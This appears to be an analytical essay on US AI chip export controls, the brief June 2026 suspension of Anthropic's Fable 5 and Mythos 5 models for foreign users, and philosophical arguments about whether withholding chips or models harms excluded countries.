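Because the rule was withdrawn, nobody could test the prediction about chips. The US government also made switching riskier at the same time. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported new guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. A country that stayed with Nvidia after that may have preferred Nvidia's chips or feared the penalty. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were reportedly renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

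The forecast about open models was more accurate, since many users abroad have adopted Chinese models. But the Diffusion Rule is very unlikely to have been the main cause. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a week after the rule was announced, at a small fraction of the price of its closest American competitor, and Chinese models kept spreading long after the Bureau dropped the rule.

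### From non-enforcement to rescission

The Bureau promised a replacement in May 2025 but took eighteen months to remove the old rule, and in the meantime companies had to rely on a press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. A cautious lender in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur could see that the cap was still law and that only an official's instruction to staff kept it from being enforced.

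US policy now favoured selling American technology abroad, on terms Washington could adjust for each buyer, as it did for the United Arab Emirates. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched a programme to promote "full-stack" packages of American AI products, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In January 2026 the Bureau implemented the president's decision to permit H200 sales to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow exports of up to a million chips.

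That is about twenty times the number of H100s the cap would have allowed India, whose population is similar to China's, and the H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100. One of the cap's main purposes was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Had it still been in force, India would have borne the burden of maintaining a barrier that the United States itself had partly opened. The cap would have kept some value, because the newest chips remained off limits to China, but India's net burden would have risen.

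The Commerce Department sent a final replacement rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to the US regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Around the same time, Tom's Hardware reported on draft rules that set requirements by the size of an order. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a simplified review, and medium-sized projects would need clearance before applying for a licence. For the largest clusters, the host country's government would have to negotiate with Washington and invest in American AI infrastructure. In a statement that Tom's Hardware also reported, the Commerce Department denied that it was going back to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". But a country with little money to invest abroad might well have preferred the old rule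 to the draft.

A new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The rule ended the caps and added the licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia. It also gave data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster.

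The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued in May 2025 that if Washington imposed controls on one set of countries, smuggling would move elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of Asia or to Latin America, and force further rounds of controls. It thought officials might eventually tire of this and return to broad tiers. The new list, which covers four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, fits the first part of the forecast, but officials have not returned to broad tiers.

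### Were middle-tier countries better off with bargaining?

The rule's withdrawal probably left most middle-tier countries a little better off. After November 2026, a country such as Poland no longer faced a cap, or a licence requirement based solely on its location, and EU members were no longer divided into two classes. But the practical gain was small, because Poland had used so little computing power that the cap would not have limited it for years.

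The countries with ambitious plans are a harder case. Malaysia had eighteen months without a cap, and investors took advantage of them, but some of the projects they planned may now be hard to finance or to fill. A property consultant in Johor, the centre of the Malaysian industry, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but that capital had "not fled the market", and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former project manager, speaking anonymously, predicted that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Losses on that scale have not been measured, but a company that built for Chinese tenants in 2026 could end up worse off than if a cap had deterred it in 2025.

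Bargaining also made access less predictable. The Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days to prepare and specified how much access every country could expect until the end of 2027. The Bureau filed the rule's replacement for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later. The United Arab Emirates could deal with such uncertainty by negotiating, because it had energy and capital that American companies wanted, but most middle-tier countries have less to offer.

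The Diffusion Rule also involved bargaining, since a government could double its cap by accepting American terms. But a government that refused would still have had a cap of 49,900 chips, and its universities and hospitals could have placed small orders without applying for a US licence. A version of the rule with higher caps and a single tier for the EU might have served many of these countries better than either the original or what followed it.

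## The June 2026 cut-off of frontier models and what it cost users abroad

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to frontier models that people abroad were already using, and it made no exception for close allies. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, would have limited chips that middle-tier countries had not yet bought. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks and most users had a substitute, so the direct loss was probably small, but foreign customers learned how quickly their access could end.

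### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On Friday, 12 June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, 11:21 pm in Paris. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, the company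 switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption covered these partners' foreign staff. An Indian engineer could therefore use the model at an exempt American company but not at a power company in Mumbai.

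The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A small number of partners |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Some US organisations |
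| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | Some US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

For the first two weeks, neither Americans nor foreigners had access, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. The unequal treatment the government had ordered became visible on 26 June.

The removal of the licence requirement was also conditional. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter, reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, which included working with the government on protocols for future models.

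### What users abroad lost

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their production work had to stop mid-task. Companies that used the models through a large cloud provider lost access at the same moment, because the order applied to Anthropic no matter who distributed its models. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Woodward and Rogoyski give no figures for how many businesses lost work or how much that work was worth.

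The models were also only three days old. A software firm can switch to a new model in an afternoon, but few organisations could have retrained staff or rewritten procedures around Fable 5 in that time. Anthropic's older models stayed available. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that hardly any work in the European economy needed the two newest models, apart from some cyber defence, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do many of the same tasks about as well. The harm from losing access was therefore the gap in capability between Fable 5 and the next-best model for 19 days. The same order would have done far more harm if it had applied to a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year.

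Customers had no warning and usually no claim under their contracts. A contract can make a supplier pay when its service fails, but here the law required the supplier to stop. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Mayer Brown gives that argument some support, noting that the Commerce Department had long advised that using software remotely was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. But the suit sought only to cancel the order, which would have restored the service without compensating anyone for the interruption.

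Cyber defenders had a better reason to complain than most users because they had the fewest good substitutes. Britain asked for an exemption and the US government refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Yet Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis.

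The European Union lost only an offer of access to Mythos. Chatham House says that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said at the time that the agency had no active access. The two sides still had to agree on security arrangements. According to MLex, the European Commission said that the invitation had not yet "concretely" led to a result. The order may have delayed ENISA, but it did not interrupt any work there.

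Some of the disruption to users continued after the cut-off ended. Before bringing Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This affected users everywhere, including those whose governments had no part in the negotiations.

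### Did the government's reasons fit a ban on all foreigners?

The order's legal basis was partly the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' publicly known hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. But it says that requiring a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country, is unprecedented.

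A risk of Russian misuse is a good reason to keep the models from Russia, and perhaps from anyone whose identity Anthropic could not check, but a much weaker reason to keep them from British government testers. US officials could reply that someone in Moscow can use an account opened in London, and that they had no time to draw up a list of safe users. That might explain the order of 12 June, but it explains less well why they turned Britain down the following week or readmitted only American organisations on 26 June.

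It is also unclear whether the order lowered the risk by much. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. It also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is roughly right, an attacker could have used another model, and even a modest burden on foreign users would outweigh their share of the benefit. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) said that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

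Officials who had just learned of the report could not be sure of any of this, and a short pause while they investigated may have been reasonable. But the government ordered a pause only for foreigners. An American criminal could have used the same technique, so caution was a reason to pause the model for everyone.

### The reaction abroad

In the best-known response, French President Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit on 17 June, "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models. The European Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that Europe was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk", according to China Daily (2026).

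These remarks show that allies were angry, but not that they bought less from American companies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI, but neither gives sales figures. Cooperation between security specialists seems to have survived. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that trust between European and American cyber communities stayed strong after years of joint operations, although prominent figures called the restriction an own goal.

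The Peterson Institute for International Economics warned in July that ad hoc American controls on models could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the institute when they warn that Beijing could restrict its models too, for instance after someone uses one to attack Chinese interests.

Chatham House objects most to how quickly US policy changed. Within three weeks the US government barred all foreigners, readmitted a few American organisations and then dropped the controls, which gave investors confusing signals and made international cooperation on AI harder just before the first United Nations dialogue on the subject. This uncertainty probably harmed foreign users more than the interruption did. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and to store an open-weight model locally. Following this advice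 costs a company a little money every year, even if it is never cut off again.

### Project Glasswing and the choice of who gets in

Two months before the order, Anthropic had itself decided to withhold a model from most of the world. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

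On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. It did not name the countries. The Financial Times listed fourteen, which Business Today (2026) repeats: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list is incomplete, and Anthropic declined to confirm it, according to IDM. The fourteen include no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. All but India and Switzerland had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule.

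A company choosing partners on technical grounds could well have chosen much the same ones as a government favouring its allies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Software used on that scale comes mostly from rich countries. Selecting partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it leaves out systems such as the tax office or electricity grid of a country of five million, unless they run on software that other countries use too.

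Project Glasswing still benefited many people outside it. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when a partner repairs a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Nairobi that installs the update is safer even if it has never used Mythos. The June order brought no comparable benefit to the people it excluded, apart from whatever reduction in risk it achieved. Nobody lost access because of Glasswing either, since Mythos Preview had never been on general sale.

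However, company choices and government orders were already hard to tell apart. Anthropic expanded the programme after weeks of work with the US government and others, and India had reportedly discussed access with American officials. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request.

Access has since widened. In August, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) told defenders in Thailand, which is not on the Financial Times list, that they could benefit from Mythos 5 through Anthropic's security partners. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now lets even individual researchers apply for the lowest of three levels of access, and the company aims to decide within two days. But Anthropic reviews every application for the highest level, which covers testing systems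 such as power grids, together with the US government, so a foreign grid operator that needs this level still depends on the US government's opinion of it.

### Losing a service compared with never receiving chips

Suppose a bank in Milan uses an American model to check its code, and the Brazilian university is still waiting for its chips. If the US government cuts off the model and blocks the chips on the same day, the bank's loss is largest at the start, because its staff have to stop work and find another model. After a few weeks, the bank loses only the difference in quality between the two models. The university loses almost nothing on the first day, but its loss grows as its planned research goes undone.

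The bank's loss is also easier to reverse. Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day after the controls ended, whereas making up for a data centre that nobody built takes years. On the other hand, the university can keep using chips once it has them, while the bank needs the provider's permission for every request it sends to the model.

The bank has also relied on the model. It may have dismissed a contractor or promised its customers something it can no longer deliver, and these losses add to the loss of the model itself. Whether this reliance makes the withdrawal a harm, while refusing chips is only a failure to benefit, depends on the baseline used for comparison. ENISA was closer to the university's position, since it had prepared for a tool it did not yet have.

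### Is access part of national cyber defence?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the episode that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that another state can now revoke it. They have good evidence that the models help defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and engineers fixed it before anyone exploited it. The open-weight alternative is weaker at the hardest tasks. In a test on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, the best closed models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases on average, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in none.

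A country may not always be badly exposed when its own defenders lose access, because much of the software it depends on comes from foreign companies. If those companies keep their access, they can find the flaws and send out fixes, and the country mainly needs to install them promptly. It still needs a frontier model of its own for code that nobody else uses and for investigating attacks on its own networks. Neither Woodward and Rogoyski nor Chatham House identifies an intrusion that succeeded because defenders lacked the two models in June.

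Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. They add that a poor country would almost certainly gain more protection by spending a pound on fixing these failings than on training a model. This is a persuasive argument against building a national frontier model, but a less persuasive reason not to worry about access, because paying to use a foreign model costs far less than training one, and a government can do that and fix its basic failings too. The two also complement each other. A published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, so as frontier models find more flaws, a country that is slow to install updates becomes easier to attack.

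The claim is therefore plausible as a forecast but slightly overstates the situation in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that much of the evidence about AI-run attacks comes from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its own model. They also accept that hacking ability may level off, which would keep older models good enough for defence for longer. But they think it would be unwise to plan on that, because the best public models in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as their predecessors had eighteen months earlier.

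A government that wants a fallback Washington cannot switch off needs chips as well as an open-weight model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, a small order by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. But since November 2026, a buyer in Brazil or Malaysia may need an American licence even for an order that small.

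## Does withholding chips or models harm a country or only fail to benefit it?

If the US government refuses to license a foreign order for chips or models, it can say that it has only declined to help the buyer, not harmed it. Whether this is true matters because most people think that harming someone requires a much stronger reason than not helping them, and that whoever does the harm usually owes the victim something afterwards.

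In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot illustrates the difference with two rescues. In the first, rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide leave one person elsewhere to die because they don't have time to save everyone. In the second, one person is trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most of us think the rescuers may leave the person behind in the first and may not drive over him in the second. Foot argues that this is because people have rights against interference as well as rights to goods or services, and interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding goods or services from them.

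In the earlier example, a weak restriction costs the small country $1.25 billion and gains the restricting state $10 billion. The restricting state can reasonably point to its larger gain if the restriction only fails to benefit the small country, but that gain is not enough by itself if the restriction harms it. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, argued that a person's body would not really be his if others could injure him whenever they gained more than he lost. A country's commercial plans deserve less protection than a body, but a country has little say over its own development if others may block its trade whenever they gain by doing so.

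Some philosophers reject the moral distinction between harming and failing to benefit. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who wants his young cousin dead, finds him already drowning, and watches. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Foot replies that we owe children a special duty of care, so the man who watches also violates a strict duty, and we can learn little from the example about cases where no such duty exists. If Rachels is right, "we only failed to help" is a poor excuse for the restricting state.

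### The argument that there is no harm

The restricting state's argument, in full, is:

1. An excluded country has no claim to chips or models that others made.
2. Withholding something from someone who has no claim to it does not harm them.
3. Restrictions only withhold chips and models.
4. Therefore, restrictions do not harm excluded countries.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Some people think that everyone has a claim to share in the benefits of new technology, which would make premise 1 false, but we can grant it for now. Brazil did not design the chips, make them or pay for them. Premise 3 is more obviously weak, because governments and companies do several quite different things that we might call withholding.

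### Four ways to leave a farmer without water

Bruno's crop is dying in a drought, and a pump would save it. Ana, who makes pumps in a nearby town, refuses to sell him one. Her refusal may be unkind, but she only allows the harm, because she did not cause the drought and has not stopped anyone else from helping. An AI company that decides by itself not to sell a model abroad is in much the same position. Anthropic was in this position when it limited Mythos Preview to partners it had chosen.

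Now suppose Ana wants to sell Bruno the pump and he has the money, but the mayor of her town forbids the sale. Like Ana, the mayor did not cause the drought, but he does not own the pump, and Bruno would have had it if the mayor had not intervened. A US official who refuses Nvidia a licence to supply a willing buyer is more like the mayor than like Ana.

Philosophers have argued for decades about similar cases, in which someone removes a protection instead of attacking the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two from Jeff McMahan. In one, a person jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and an enemy pulls the net away. In the other, a man learns that his accountant is about to donate 10% of the man's income to save lives in a poor village, and phones to stop the payment. Most people think that the enemy kills and that the man on the phone only lets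 people die, though both act to remove something that would have saved a life.

McMahan's explanation in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) is that someone who withdraws a protection allows harm, rather than doing it, only if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him or has not yet begun to work. The mayor did not provide the pump, so he does harm if we extend McMahan's account to protection that is on offer but not yet in place. The mayor might reply that he acts for the whole town, including Ana, since McMahan accepts that one firefighter can move another's net. But this is hard to maintain while Ana is protesting against the ban.

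Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks that, other things being equal, this is no worse than letting them die, but that it is worse if the person who interferes does not own what those people need. The pump belongs to Ana, so on this view too the mayor needs a better reason than Ana does.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish between doing, allowing and enabling harm. Woollard (2019) illustrates their account with a runaway cart in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. If Sue pushes the cart and it hits Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm, because she has done something relevant but no complete causal process runs from her to Bill. Barry and Øverland hold that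 people must bear greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater costs still to avoid doing it.

Their reason is that enablers make the victim worse off by being there. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), Barry writes that the victim can tell them, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around". Bruno can say this to the mayor but not to Ana. A reviewer of Barry and Øverland's book, *Responding to Global Poverty*, doubts that this explains the distinction, since we must already know how someone was causally involved before we can work out whether their presence left the victim worse off. That is a problem for the theory, but Bruno's complaint seems reasonable even if the theory doesn't explain why.

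Foot's own classification is the most favourable to the mayor, because she counts removing a barrier as allowing harm. But she also thinks interference is harder to justify than withholding, and the mayor is certainly interfering with Ana.

It also matters whether Bruno has already paid. Woollard imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is safe only because a parked car stands in its path. Woollard thinks Bob does harm if he drives off in Victor's car, but merely allows harm if the car is his own. Barry classifies both as enabling harm, but agrees that taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights. A state that blocks the delivery of chips a foreign university has already bought therefore has more to justify than one that refuses permission before any sale.

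Next, suppose that Carla, who lives in another town, offers Bruno a pump. Ana's mayor has no authority over Carla, so he warns her that she will never get tools from his town again if she sells, and she turns Bruno away. The mayor can no longer say that he is regulating his own townspeople. The foreign direct product rule can likewise lead a Taiwanese manufacturer to turn away a Brazilian buyer. US sanctions have raised a similar legal issue. *Secondary Sanctions*, an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, describes how the United States forces foreign firms to choose between access to the US market and business with the targets of US sanctions. It argues that at least some of these measures are of doubtful legality under the customary law of jurisdiction.

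The mayor's best answer is that Carla makes her pumps with his town's tools and accepted conditions when she bought the tools. That answer is fair if true, but much weaker if he added the conditions after she had equipped her workshop and could not replace the tools. A chipmaker that bought its American equipment before the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its rules could make the same complaint.

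The mayor acts even worse if he then offers Bruno a pump on harsh terms. Barry thinks that exploiting someone is usually less serious than harming them, because an exploiter offers a way out of a situation he did not create. He makes an exception for exploiters who also prevent others from helping. A government that blocks other suppliers and then sells chips for political concessions cannot defend the bargain just by pointing out that the buyer accepted it.

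Finally, suppose Ana has been piping water to Bruno for years and closes the valve. On McMahan's account she merely allows harm, since she provided the water and would have to keep providing it. But Bruno had relied on the water and replaced his hardy millet with rice. Without Ana he would still be growing millet, so he can complain about losing his crop, though not about losing the water, which he had only because of her. A season's notice would have prevented most of this loss.

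In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic stop serving users it was willing to keep serving. The government was therefore more like someone who removes another person's net than like Ana, who closed her own valve. US officials could object that the enemy in McMahan's story is malicious and they were not. Samuel Rickless argues that malice distorts our judgement of that case, and that a passer-by who moved a net from one falling person to catch five others would only be allowing harm. His comparison helps the officials to the extent that their order protected other people.

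Premise 3 is therefore false of most government restrictions, because they stop other people from supplying chips or models. But these restrictions don't necessarily cause harm. If Bruno's crop is healthy and he wants the pump to farm a second field, the mayor's ban costs him a profit but doesn't expose him to a drought. A country that needs a model to protect its hospitals from hackers is like Bruno in the drought, while a country that wants to build a hosting industry is more like Bruno with his second field. Whether losing that opportunity is a harm depends on the baseline.

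### Worse off than what?

In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, Patten distinguishes comparisons with the past from comparisons with what would otherwise have happened. He adds that some philosophers define that alternative as what justice would require. We can call these the historical, counterfactual and moralised baselines.

A hypothetical country had 10,000 advanced chips in 2025 and has 30,000 in 2027 under a US restriction. Without the restriction, it would have 60,000. The moralised baseline depends on what we think fair rules would allow, so the table gives two versions, each based on rules that would also limit American companies.

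| Baseline | Chips for comparison | Difference in 2027 | Is the country worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical: what it had in 2025 | 10,000 | +20,000 | No |
| Counterfactual: no restriction | 60,000 | −30,000 | Yes |
| Moralised: generous fair rules | 45,000 | −15,000 | Yes, by half as much |
| Moralised: strict fair rules | 25,000 | +5,000 | No |

The historical baseline is easy to apply because we can look up how people fared earlier. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Thomas Pogge quotes Mathias Risse's view that it is the only benchmark we can make sense of in debates about global poverty, and that by this standard the last few centuries have brought enormous improvements. Pogge replies that if we cannot know how the poor would have fared in a different history, nobody can defend the rich by saying that poverty would have been just as bad. The historical baseline also absurdly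 implies that a mayor who blocked every improvement to Bruno's farm for thirty years never harmed him. But the baseline does explain why cutting off a service seems worse than refusing a sale. Users of Fable 5 lost something they had, whereas a middle-tier country under the AI Diffusion Rule would usually have kept its chips and gained more slowly.

We should be careful with that impression, because people react differently to the same outcome when someone describes it as a loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a treatment plan for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One plan was preferred to a gamble by 72% of people when it was described as certain to save 200, but by only 22% when it was described as leaving 400 to die. A minister who says Washington "took away" his country's AI industry and an official who says Washington "slowed its growth"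 may be describing the same number of chips.

The counterfactual baseline is closer to how we usually think about harm, but someone has to say what would have happened instead. For buyers in the Gulf, the alternative to the Diffusion Rule could be the stricter rules that came before it or no restriction at all. The baseline also gives strange results when several parties would have done the same thing. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refuse to sell a country chipmaking machines, each can say that its refusal made no difference. Barry discusses ten people who each pour waste into a river and poison a woman downstream, when any five of them would have been enough. He holds all ten responsible, though he thinks each has a weaker reason to refrain than someone whose waste makes the difference. By this reasoning, governments that coordinate their controls share responsibility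 for the harm.

On the moralised baseline, a country is worse off only if it has less than it would under fair rules. Premise 2 of the no-harm argument is then true almost by definition, but it adds little, because we have to know what the country is entitled to before we can say whether anyone has harmed it. The argument therefore depends on premise 1, which is too weak to support the conclusion. For example, Bruno may have no claim to Ana's pump and still have a claim that the mayor not stop her from selling it to him.

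On the counterfactual baseline, premise 2 is false because Bruno is worse off than he would have been without the ban, whatever he was entitled to. On the historical baseline, it is true of chips that never arrived but false of a service that users lost. No baseline lets the no-harm argument cover every restriction without assuming its conclusion.

### Fabre's right to trade

Cécile Fabre gives the most developed account of a claim not to be stopped from trading. As Christian Barry summarises her view in a review of *Economic Statecraft*, human rights protect the freedoms and resources that people need to live flourishing lives. These include rights to own and exchange property, so people have a presumptive right to trade, including across borders. A state that interferes with a sale between consenting parties must therefore justify the interference to both.

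The right is only presumptive, and Fabre's book is in large part a defence of sanctions. Hecht (2020), in a review of *Economic Statecraft*, summarises the defence in three steps. People whose trade contributes to human rights violations have no right to that trade. People who don't contribute may still have to bear some of the cost of stopping the violations, because they owe help to the victims. And a state may sometimes impose costs even on people with no such duty, as the lesser evil. In every case the sanctions must be necessary, proportionate and reasonably effective. Fabre thinks anyone may enforce human rights, wherever the victim and the offender live, so her argument also applies to sellers outside the state's jurisdiction, and would apply to Carla if she were selling to a torturer.

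A Malaysian company that knowingly passes chips to a military unit that commits abuses has no complaint on this account. A Brazilian university has done nothing like that, so the US government would have to show that the university ought to bear the burden for the sake of others, or that refusing its order for chips is the lesser evil. Fabre advises caution where the effects are uncertain. She thinks we have stronger reasons to avoid wrongly doing harm than to avoid wrongly allowing it, and she favours narrow sanctions on those for whom there is strong evidence of links to serious violations. A cap on chip exports to about 150 countries would be hard to defend by that standard. The November 2026 rule's limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies is easier to defend, because it depends on what the buyer does with the chips.

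As Hecht points out, Fabre starts from a revisionist view of property. She thinks the rich do not fully own what they hold beyond their own needs until they have met their duties to people who lack enough. Many people who believe in free trade would reject this. A right based on the needs of a flourishing life also may not cover a cluster of 13,000 of the world's fastest chips, though it protects a clinic's purchase of medical equipment much more clearly.

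Barry's objection is more helpful to the restricting state. Fabre treats a government that declines to impose sanctions as at most allowing others to do wrong. Barry replies that a government that permits trade with an oppressive regime does more than allow wrongdoing, because its courts and property law protect what its citizens acquire in that trade. If Barry is right, a state that lets its companies sell chips to a dangerous buyer risks contributing to the harm, and Fabre's reason for caution is weaker.

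### Do imposed rules harm the poor?

Thomas Pogge's argument is about rules that powerful states impose on everyone. He agrees with libertarians that our strictest duty is not to harm, but disagrees with them about whether rich countries comply with it. In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right* (2007), he imagines a ruler who takes half of his farmers' harvest for export. Many of his subjects starve, as he could easily have foreseen. Even people who deny that the poor have a right to be fed would say that the ruler violates his subjects' rights. Pogge concludes that people have a right not to be treated in ways that foreseeably and avoidably deprive them of their livelihood.

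He thinks rich countries violate this right through the world economic order. His best-known example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let rich countries keep high tariffs and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on farm subsidies while poor countries had to open their markets. He objects to how little rich countries open their own markets, not to trade itself.

Pogge's argument fits AI export controls better than it fits the WTO in one respect. A single government wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, could foresee roughly which countries would lose, and could have written it differently, whereas more than a hundred governments agreed to the WTO's rules. But the right Pogge invokes protects livelihoods, and most of the loss in the IMF paper's limited-access scenario would not deprive anyone of food or shelter. His argument would apply much more strongly to a restriction that stopped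 a rural clinic from diagnosing tuberculosis than to one that kept a second data centre out of Johor.

Patten argues that Pogge faces a dilemma over the baseline for measuring harm. Suppose that 18 million people a year die of poverty and that only 2 million would die under fair international rules. The existing rules would then be responsible for 16 million deaths, and rich countries could nearly end poverty deaths just by ceasing to do harm. Patten does not find numbers like these credible, because governments often fail their own poor even when international rules favour them. So if harm is measured against fair rules, ending it would leave a great deal of poverty. Pogge could instead define harm as any outcome in which people avoidably fall below a minimum. Ending harm would then end severe poverty by definition, but the duty "not to harm" would include most of what other people call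 a duty to help.

How much US restrictions on chips or models harm a country depends on what we compare its situation with. If we compare it with how the country would fare under fair rules, the United States is responsible only for the shortfall caused by restricting the country too tightly, not for its weak electricity grid or lack of engineers. If we compare it with a world in which everyone has good access to AI, the United States harms every country without that access, even one whose own government never built the grid. The comparison with fair rules is more plausible, and on that comparison the harm is real but often small.

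A restricting state might still blame the grid for everything. Pogge considers the United Nations sanctions on Iraq. Supporters of the sanctions could blame Saddam Hussein for spending on palaces and the army while Iraqis went without, and Hussein could answer that his spending would have deprived nobody if there had been no sanctions. Both could be right about the causes, which makes responsibility hard to divide but does not show that either had none.

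Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* makes a different criticism, that Pogge's idea of contributing to harm is too broad. Barry and Øverland think that many of his examples are cases of exploitation, and that where rich countries do contribute to poverty, they often do so by enabling it. Pogge compares rich countries' contribution to poverty to a negligent driver's contribution to the injuries of someone he hits, but Barry and Øverland deny that this comparison is typically fair. Responsibility for enabling is still much stricter than responsibility for merely allowing. This seems the right way to think about chip controls as well, since few of them directly deprive people of something they already have.

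### The restricting state's best case

Now suppose the pump is powerful enough to drain the aquifer under every town in the valley, and that some buyers would use it that way. The mayor may surely forbid Ana to sell it to those buyers. He may also stop Carla if he can, because she has no right to sell it to them either. Bruno's need for water does not entitle him to a pump that could leave everyone else without any.

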